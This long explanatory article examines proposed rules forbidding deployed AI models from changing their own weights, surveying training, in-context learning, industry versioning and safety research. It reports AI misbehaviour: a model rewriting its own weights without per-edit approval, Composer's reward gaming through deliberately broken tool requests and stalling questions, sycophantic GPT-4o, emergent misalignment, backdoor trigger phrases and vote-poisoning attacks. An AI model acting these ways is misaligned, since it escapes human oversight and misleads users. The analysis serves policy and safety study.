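# Rules that would bar AI models from changing their own weights

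## What a deployed model stores and what the rule would freeze

A static-weight rule is a proposed legal limit that would let a company run an AI model but forbid the model to change its own weights without human approval. Weights are the stored numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. No country appears to have enacted the rule in that bare form, though several laws and bills come close. Much of the difficulty in writing such a rule is that weights are only one of the things that determine a model's output.

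### Weights, architecture, training and inference

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long calculation. It takes in text as a row of numbers and puts out a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The architecture is the fixed plan that specifies which operations run and in what order. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that those operations multiply and add. Training sets their values, rather than a person typing them in. They are stored in a file, and a "27B" model has about 27 billion of them.

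The smallest possible model has one weight. Let its architecture be "multiply the input by the weight", and let the weight w be 2. An input of 3 gives 6. Suppose the right answer was 9. A training step first measures the error, commonly as a squared difference, which here is (6 − 9)² = 9. Next comes the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes:

gradient = 2 × (output − target) × input = 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18

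The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. Gradient descent, the standard training method, therefore moves the weight against the gradient by a small fraction, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01:

new weight = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18

The same input now gives 6.54, and the squared error has dropped from 9 to about 6.05. Real training repeats this over enormous numbers of examples, adjusting all the weights at once.

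Without the step, the original model gives 6 for an input of 3, 10 for an input of 5, and 6 again for a second input of 3. After a million inputs, the weight is still 2. This is inference, and a rule that permits inference allows all of it, even when the answers are wrong.

The training step had four parts: compute the output, measure the error, compute the gradient, and overwrite the weight. Only the overwriting changes the file, so a computer could repeat the other three any number of times without changing the model.

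Weights can also be overwritten without gradients. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave an open 27B model access to its own weights through a Python session that blocked gradients and training software. The model ran tests on itself and wrote new values directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. A law against "training" would arguably not cover such edits. A law would cover them if it prohibited replacing stored weights with new values by any method, which is what "weight update" means from here on.

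### Everything else that settles an output

Two copies of one weights file can behave quite differently, because a good deal of other machinery stands between the file and the answer.

| What affects the output | Who normally changes it | How long it lasts | Does a rule about weights reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by training | Until the developer replaces the file | Yes |
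| Architecture | The developer, before training | Usually the model's whole life | Only if the rule names it |
| Adapters: small sets of extra weights added to a model | The developer, or a customer who wants a specialised version | Until someone removes them | Depends on the wording |
| Runtime state: numbers the model computes and keeps while running, such as its cache of earlier input | The running model, at every token | Usually one session | Normally no |
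| Context: the text and other input the model can read | Users, the developer's instructions, results from tools | One conversation or task | No |
| External memory: notes and records outside the model | The model through its tools, or people | Until someone deletes it | No |
| Scaffold code: the software that supplies prompts and tools and controls the run | Engineers at the developer or the customer | Until the next software update | No |
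| Sampling settings: how the software picks a token from the probabilities | The developer or the customer | As little as one request | No |

The line between weights and context is the clearest of these, and it can be stated exactly. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on 20 facts, one after another, starting from its original weights, θ₀, and reaching weights θᵢ after fact number i. In the test, the model with weights θᵢ answers a question without the fact in its prompt, so anything it has learned must be in the weights. In the comparison, the model with weights θ₀ answers the same question with the fact in its prompt. Both can produce the same right answer, but the second is in-context learning, where the model improves by using material in the context while its weights stay the same. A static-weight rule would not restrict it.

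In-context learning is temporary by itself, but external memory makes it last. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks in banking. After each failure, their system received the correct sequence of actions, and the model wrote itself a rule in an external store that it could search on later attempts. The success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, rose from 0.248 to 0.397 with no change to its weights. The researchers work for a company that builds such memory systems, so they had an interest in the result, but the benchmark's scoring was almost entirely automatic. The result suggests that a model can keep gaining abilities after its weights are frozen.

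One reason to single out the weights is that changes to them are hard to trace. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep memory between tasks, points out that once someone has edited a fact in the weights, nothing in them shows what was there before or how to restore it. People can read a note stored outside the weights and, at least in principle, undo it.

The line between changing a model's weights and changing its sampling settings can look arbitrary. Suppose two possible next tokens have scores of 2 and 1. The software divides these scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the first token has a 73% chance. Halving the temperature raises that to 88%. Doubling all the weights in the model's last layer has the same effect, because the scores become 4 and 2. The two changes are identical to a user,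 yet the rule forbids only the change to the weights. Fan and colleagues encountered the same equivalence, and their software rejected edits that only rescaled a whole block of weights.

A drafter would have trouble deciding whether the rule covers adapters and runtime state. An adapter leaves the original file untouched, so "the model's weights" might or might not include it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) groups updated weights, adapters and certain fast-changing parameters together because all of them can store experience after deployment. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes MemoryLLM, a system with a fixed main network and an added pool of learnable memory that takes part in the model's internal computation. An inspector who checked only the main network would never see a change. Some newer designs rewrite parts of their runtime state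 as though they were weights, or run gradient steps while they process input.

### The rule in one sentence

Under the rule, a deployed AI model may run but may not change its own weights or architecture without human approval. "Deployed" here includes models used inside the company that built them as well as those sold to the public, although some legal texts use the word only for public release.

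The rule would freeze a model's weights and architecture. Freezing the weights is attractive partly because safety testing is already tied to them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model gathers a benchmark report, a red-team review (a test by people trying to make it misbehave) and integration tests, all of which refer to one specific set of stored numbers. If those numbers change, the documents no longer describe the model in use. The architecture has to be frozen too, because otherwise the rule would be easy to evade. If the toy model's weight stays at 2 but its architecture changes from "multiply" to "multiply, then add 3", an input of 3 gives the correct 9.

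The rule bars a model from making any change to its own weights, whether the change improves the model, damages it or has no measurable effect. An inspector therefore doesn't have to judge the effect of a change.

The rule also depends on who makes the change, which drafters usually specify with a word like "autonomously". A developer may retrain a model, test it and release a new version, but a model may not do the same to itself. This distinction is less clear in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. The researchers set up the sessions and supplied the tools and practice problems. The running model's weights never changed during a session, because the edits applied to a separate set. In the later version of the experiment, the researchers' software tested each proposed edit once on reserved problems, and the model then chose whether to submit it. The model withdrew in five of the first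 eight such sessions, and whenever it did submit an edit, the edited version replaced the model in use.

People approved the sessions, but nobody approved any particular edit. A lawyer reading the rule literally could also argue that the model changed a copy, not its own weights. For the rule to mean much, it would have to require approval of the edit itself and count a copy that takes over the model's job as the model.

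### From Good's machines to the Beijing statement

People hoped for machines that change themselves long before they worried about them. Fan and colleagues open with Alan Turing's 1947 remark that "letting the machine alter its own instructions" would enable it to learn from experience. Such self-alteration is close to what a static-weight rule forbids.

People usually trace the worry to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The argument depends on the first machine being skilled at design and on each round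 of design continuing to produce improvements. It doesn't require a machine to alter itself, since Good's machine could build a successor while staying exactly as its makers left it.

Recursive self-improvement, the modern name for this loop, mostly keeps Good's sense. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) use it for the point at which AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor. They report that some people expect this as early as the summer of 2027. Bills in Congress and proposals in California now address the subject. A rule that only required static weights would prohibit Turing's machine but allow Good's, which is probably the rule's most serious gap.

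The 2024 Beijing statement tried to cover both. Researchers met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March of that year under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). IDAIS lists Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the signatories. Under the first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system "should be able to" copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. The ban also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

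The Beijing wording is broader than a static-weight rule in most respects. It covers copying, which changes no weights, and the creation of successors. "Improve itself" could also cover the outside memory that helped Claude Sonnet 5 with its banking tasks. The wording requires human assistance as well as approval, and "should be able to" restricts what a system can do, which is much harder to check than what it has done. The red line is narrower in one respect, because a model that rewrote its weights without improving would not clearly have crossed it.

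The statement is a non-binding appeal by scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a follow-up from the group's Venice meeting, would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

### How companies serve models in late 2026

Commercial practice already closely resembles the rule. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page for software developers, states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and gives each new version a new ID. The practice goes back at least to Claude 3. When users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison recorded, that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same unchanging file.

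OpenAI offers something similar. Its page for *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots that let customers "lock in a specific version". Some names, however, are not tied to one version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could in principle point such a name at different weights without the customer changing any code.

A model's behaviour can change even if its weights file stays fixed. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers (programs that screen requests or answers) and sampling logic can all change, sometimes causing small differences in behaviour. A router can have a larger effect by sending a request to a different model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shared its underlying model with another product, Claude Mythos 5, but automatically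 passed certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

These promises are also made to customers about the versions customers pay for, so the promises don't cover a copy that a company keeps training internally.

None of the large developers seems to have marketed a model between October and December 2026 as one that learns continually from use. In November, Elon Musk's company xAI was still following the usual practice of training a model before releasing it. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) describes a numbered version that finishes one stage of training and enters another before it reaches users. The nearest thing to an exception is Mind Lab, a Chinese start-up that entered the field of continual learning with a model in September, according to Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了*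 (2026). Mind Lab says it aims to make training a model as simple as using one, which sounds more like a convenient way for people to retrain models than a model that retrains itself.

No law requires the industry to work this way. A technical reason for it, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), is that a model often gets worse at old tasks when it learns new ones by changing its weights.

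## What goes wrong when a model keeps training, and what freezing it costs

Further training can weaken a model's performance on tasks it learned earlier, including refusing dangerous requests. This is the main argument for freezing weights, since each update makes earlier safety tests a poorer guide to the model people are using. The original developer's tests can't find this damage because, as *SafeTune* (2026) points out, it is in the deployed checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and not in the base model the developer released.

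The argument would matter much less if small updates had small effects, since a company could then test a model once and accept a little drift. Most of the evidence on this comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In nearly all of these experiments people chose the data and started the run, so the results concern updates in general, whoever starts them.

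### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Mixing 500 safety examples into the training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share only to 19.7%, and 1,000 examples did no better.

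Both models are long out of date, but newer models show the same effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B started at 0.7%, and its versions with all weights retrained ended between 53.5% and 84.4%.

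The effect depended heavily on the training data. Alpaca weakened refusals in every model tested. School mathematics problems mostly left refusals unchanged, but in one model, OLMo-2-13B, compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. A developer probably could not have predicted that exception by reading the problems.

To see what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues also trained a probe on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At the last token of the request, it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between the two kinds had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models whose refusals had weakened. These models complied with harmful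 requests even though their internal numbers still differed between harmful and harmless ones, whereas Qi and colleagues had suggested that models might be forgetting their safety training.

Much of the damage also came early. In a set of runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance rose 22 points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps, or about 200 examples. An exemption for "minor" updates would let much of this damage through if it measured size by the amount of training.

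Testing again after every update helps, but the tests are noisy. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one small model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, though some of that gap may come from randomness in the model's answers. Approving a training recipe therefore gives less assurance than approving the weights it produces.

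A retest can also miss damage that someone has hidden. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. The model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase and 63.3% with it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The resulting model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

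*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original experiment's main figures. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The second figure is probably fairer. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code can't have been the whole cause.

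Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest follow-up, training eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions from the subject each model had trained on. Their score measures how much of the available room for bad behaviour the training used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

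If a model deceives in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is the increase divided by the largest increase possible, or 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Model size did not predict the shift. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely shifted.

The two extreme results are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen may have been nearly immune only because the adapters left a large part of its unusual architecture untouched. Each combination was also run only once.

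Models trained on the insecure code scored 0.00 on average on Betley's eight questions, but their discrimination score on the broader test had risen by 0.18. A company that retested them with only the eight questions would have seen no problem.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced it but found it brittle, because it depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) lowered the rate considerably by keeping the content of the data but changing its format, for instance from requests for advice to coding tasks. The effect is therefore less general than the first reports suggested. Updates aren't much safer, though, because if formatting alone can change the outcome, a developer can hardly predict it from a description of the data.

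Freezing a model's weights would not rule out the behaviour either. The persona study identified a pattern of internal activity behind the misalignment and added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned. Up to 45.4% of that model's answers became misaligned, even though its stored weights had not changed.

### Forgetting

Researchers call a model's loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. This can happen without changing the model's average test score. Suppose a model answers six of ten questions correctly, and after more training it gets two of those six wrong but two of the other four right. Its score is still 60%, but it now fails a third of the questions it used to answer correctly.

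Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured forgetting by counting individual answers that changed from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. They compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, well below what they had expected from earlier studies, and larger models generally forgot less. After instruction training, the models lost some knowledge, particularly about culture, but improved at mathematics.

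Some of the loss may be recoverable. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes research in which part of the apparent forgetting was a failure to apply knowledge the model still had, and freezing the model's lower layers largely prevented it. Forgetting on its own looks like a manageable engineering problem, so it is a stronger argument for a rule requiring testing than for one forbidding updates.

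### Training on users' votes

When a model trains on its users' reactions, those users have some influence over its weights. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested how much influence a malicious user could gain with only prompts and upvotes. They simulated feedback from a user who got a model to produce a false claim some of the time and upvoted the claim whenever it appeared. Of the 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% were malicious.

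After training, a 7B model chose the false claim about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would probably have missed the problem. In the test with false financial news, the model chose the false story 73% of the time after training on 100 malicious votes mixed with 10,000 honest ones, up from 34%. Honest votes on other subjects apparently do little to offset malicious votes that consistently favor the same false claim.

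Two-option questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. When the researchers asked what the animal was without offering options, the model kept to its original answer in the smaller experiments. Getting the false claim into 16% of answers took 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000. The attack worked better for insecure code, which the trained model produced in 60% of open-ended tasks. The researchers used small open models, and commercial systems may have filters that would catch such votes.

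Ratings that users give in good faith can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a careful review before release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

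A static-weight rule would have permitted that update, because people had approved it.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, comes closer than most to continuously training its model Composer, which writes and edits code for users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that can produce a new version every five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward.

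The cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software turns users' reactions into rewards, calculates how to adjust the weights and writes the new values. The new version then goes through tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. If it passes, it replaces the old one.

The measured gains are modest. In tests that compared versions of Composer on live users, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13%, and delays fell 10.3%.

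Cursor used the method earlier on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours and a new model that made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer bad ones.

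People still make the decisions that determine what the model learns. The Tab team's simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. An engineer who wanted a quieter assistant would change those numbers.

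Staff also have to notice when rewards encourage the wrong behaviour, which can happen without malicious users or harmful data. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Training then favoured deliberately broken requests on tasks that Composer would probably fail, because a discarded example carried no penalty. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Engineers caught this second problem through monitoring and rewrote the reward.

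This cycle might break a static-weight rule, depending on how new versions are released. Jackson and colleagues write, "If the results are good, we deploy the checkpoint", which could mean that an engineer approves each version or that a script releases any version that passes. An engineer's sign-off would probably count as human approval. Automatic release would comply only if the rule let people approve the whole process in advance, as some medical regulators do when they accept predetermined change plans.

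Approving each version separately would require about five decisions a day for Composer and 12 to 16 for Tab. Waiting longer between versions would also interfere with training, which works best on data from the version being updated. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

### What a frozen model loses

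Most products change far less often than Composer, and for them the drawbacks of freezing build up more slowly. The simplest drawback is stale knowledge. A model whose training data ends in June has nothing in its weights about July. A search tool can put July's news into the model's context, which the rule allows, but that takes time and works only if the search finds the right page. Fresher data was one of the improvements OpenAI was trying to make with its sycophantic update.

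Repairs may also take longer, although not every repair needs new weights. OpenAI first reduced the sycophancy by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. It then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A sensible rule would allow both, as long as developers could restore a previously approved version without seeking approval again.

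Faults that every earlier version shares are harder to deal with, because restoring one of those versions would not remove them. Developers have used frequent updates to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A slow approval process would leave a known weakness open for longer, so freezing can make a model less safe as well as less useful.

How much the rule would limit personalisation depends on how it treats adapters. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and kinds of work. If every customer's adapter needed its own approval, a company with 1,000 customers would need 1,000 approvals for one round of updates. The company could instead put each customer's preferences in the prompt, but this would make the prompt longer for every request.

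A fixed model can also get worse because the world changes. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built seven models to predict which hospital patients would suffer sudden kidney damage, using admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, and tracked their accuracy over the next nine years.

The models stayed good at ranking patients by risk, but increasingly overestimated that risk. A doctor who treated everyone above a fixed risk threshold would have treated too many people. The overestimates grew over time in the regression models, which use comparatively simple formulas, and stayed small in the random forest and neural network models.

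These were small prediction models, so their figures don't apply to chatbots. But drift over nine years is slow enough that people could have retrained or recalibrated the models once a year, with tests each time. A static-weight rule would have allowed that. The rule would hurt performance most where conditions change faster than people can approve updates.

### Updates that a model starts itself

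Nearly all the harm described so far came from training that people set up. There is much less evidence about updates that a model makes without approval.

The closest evidence comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve*, in which Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that had trained on tasks of their own making. In one method, called Absolute Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model that trained on self-generated data scored worse on safety tests afterwards. When the researchers repeated the method on two 7B models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. A separate system that learned to operate a computer, choosing its practice tasks based on its recent failures, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. Shao and colleagues also found harm through memory and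 tools, which a rule about weights would not cover.

These models chose much of their own training material, but people chose the method and started the runs. A further objection, raised in *SEABench* (2026), is that comparing safety before and after self-training doesn't prove that it caused the failures, which could be due to chance or something else. This is reasonable, since changing only the seed moved the scores so much in the work by Fraser and colleagues, though the steady decline over 200 steps makes pure chance less likely. *SEABench* tests systems whose weights stay fixed, so it can't settle the question.

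Some evidence, however, suggests that unfamiliar material may do more of the damage than self-training itself. Fraser and colleagues had a small model answer the questions in two ordinary datasets and then trained it on its own answers. Its safety fell far less than when it trained on human-written answers to the same questions, and for one dataset it briefly improved. Absolute Zero instead rewards a model for solving new problems, which can take it further from its original behaviour.

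A direct test would give two copies of a model the same amount of training, let one choose its data and timing, have people choose for the other, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds. None of these studies did that. For now, the strongest reason to treat self-started updates differently is the practical one that people won't know to retest a model if they don't know its weights have changed.

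## How models learn while they run

A deployed model can learn a lot without what its developer would call an update. The mildest way is to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, a skill the model loses when the conversation ends. In the most drastic case, the model writes its own training data and its weights change as a result. Other designs fall between these two and take gradient steps on temporary numbers as they read. Some of the largest openly released models already use these intermediate designs.

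### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning works better than training for some kinds of knowledge. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts in two ways, by fine-tuning and by putting them in the context.

One of their datasets described invented celebrities in 3,600 short examples, such as one identifying Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in training, and the model then had to supply the name from the description. After plain fine-tuning, it got almost none right because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training. With the whole dataset in its context, it got nearly all of them right.

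The advantage was smaller when the facts compared nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), and it nearly disappeared for categories about which the data contained only one fact. Fine-tuned models also got some reversals right when other facts in the data supported the same conclusion. Context also has a practical limit. For the largest datasets, the researchers kept only an eighth of the documents, partly because long contexts made the model's answers worse.

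Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They had a model read the training data in its context and write out what followed from it, and fine-tuned on the data plus these inferences. This closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning, and sometimes beat in-context learning. A frozen model can therefore still learn in context, which is more flexible for some facts, and its output can later become training data.

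### Context as a change of weights

A prompt can have exactly the same effect as a particular change to the model's weights, even though the weights stay fixed. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) works out which change to the weights would match the prompt's effect.

Most current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. A small network then multiplies the resulting vector (a list of numbers) by a weight matrix W and processes it further.

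Let a be the vector that attention produces for the current token without the context, and a + d the vector it produces with the context. The context's contribution is d. With the context, the network computes

W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

To get the same result from a alone, W would need an added matrix ΔW that turns a into Wd. This one does:

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here Wd is a column of numbers, aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of a's squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives (Wd)(aᵀa) / ‖a‖². Since aᵀa is the same number as ‖a‖², the two cancel and leave Wd. So

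(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wd = W(a + d)

The formula works whenever a is not zero. The matrix is one column times one row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. Other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues proved that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It also leaves the output unchanged for any input at right angles to a.

For example, let W = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first entry of a vector and leaves the second alone, and let a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the context, the result is W(a + d) = W(1, 1) = (2, 1). Since Wd = (0, 1) and ‖a‖² = 1, ΔW is all zeros except for a 1 in the lower left corner. The rows of W + ΔW are then (2, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying this matrix by a also gives (2, 1).

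The computer running the model never performs this weight change, so Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit". The computer runs the ordinary calculation, which gives the same output as a different calculation that uses the altered weights. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, the two calculations' outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

The change also differs from token to token. Suppose the next token has a = (0, 1) and the context contributes d = (1, 0). The right answer is again W(1, 1) = (2, 1), but the patch from the previous token gives (0, 1), the same output as with no context. An exact match needs a new ΔW for every token. However, Dherin and colleagues fit a single "thought patch" to as many as 100 different queries. It came close to the real output even on queries outside that set, though only in a one-layer model trained on regression.

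The original derivation covered a simple kind of block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to every position in the text, to later blocks and to blocks that include layer normalisation, a rescaling step. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) then extended it to designs that companies use, such as Gemma and Llama. These models lack the bias terms that absorbed part of the context's effect in the earlier proof, so Goldwaser and colleagues changed the scale of a normalisation layer instead.

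Researchers tested the result on two Gemma 3 models by asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Before each token, they recomputed the patched model's weights to encode the request and everything written so far, instead of giving it the request as input. With enough numerical precision, the patched model produced the same sentence as the original, although the simplest version of the method became unstable at lower precision.

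The equivalence between a prompt and a weight change holds for any prompt, so a rule against anything equivalent to a weight change would forbid prompts. Because the equivalence holds even for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, it can't show that a model is learning from its context in any interesting sense.

### The gradient descent debate

A stronger claim is that in-context learning is itself a kind of training, in which the model runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one simplified attention layer can do exactly what one step of gradient descent does.

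Take a one-weight model that predicts y = wx, starting from w = 0, and two examples: an input of 1 should give 2, and an input of 2 should give 4. With half the average squared error as the loss, one gradient step at learning rate η moves the weight to

w = (η/2) × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 5η

At η = 0.4 the new weight w is 2, so a query of 3 gets the answer 6. An attention layer can reach the same answer without computing w. It multiplies the query by each example's input, giving 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It then multiplies each product by that example's answer and adds the results, 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Scaling the total by η/2 = 0.2 gives 6. The answers match because attention multiplies the same numbers in a different order, using the query before the examples' answers rather than after them.

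The exact construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single attention layers on random regression problems, and the layers' predictions matched those of gradient descent almost perfectly. Deeper models learned a correction that let them outperform plain gradient descent. The layers in the construction left out softmax, the step in standard attention that turns comparison scores into proportions adding up to one. The researchers expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

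In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that a transformer trained only on regression examples is a poor guide to a language model, which learns from ordinary text. Language models don't necessarily run gradient descent just because a transformer can. They tested Meta's language model LLaMa-7B and found several mismatches between its in-context learning and gradient descent.

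Learning from a prompt differs from gradient descent most clearly in its sensitivity to the order of examples. Gradient descent over a whole batch averages the examples, so shuffling them can't change the result. Shuffling eight examples in LLaMa's prompt changed its answers considerably. Variants of gradient descent that take examples in turn do depend on order, but they were much less sensitive to it than the prompted model. The proposed construction for running gradient descent inside the model would also require more than 99.99% of the entries in some of LLaMa's matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

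Fine-tuning on the prompt's examples didn't reproduce the effect of the prompt either. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, LLaMa got 42% right after fine-tuning on eight examples and 69% after 512. In-context learning reached comparable accuracy from a few examples, perhaps because the model recognised a task it already knew. Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network that might be running its own small gradient descent, and they left the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis. Leaving it open seems right, although their results make the simple version of the hypothesis hard to believe.

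Later work casts doubt on this account. Even for regression, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope and needs far fewer steps. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes experiments in which transformers trained for in-context regression failed when the kind of prompt changed, though a model that had learned the least-squares procedure should have handled the change.

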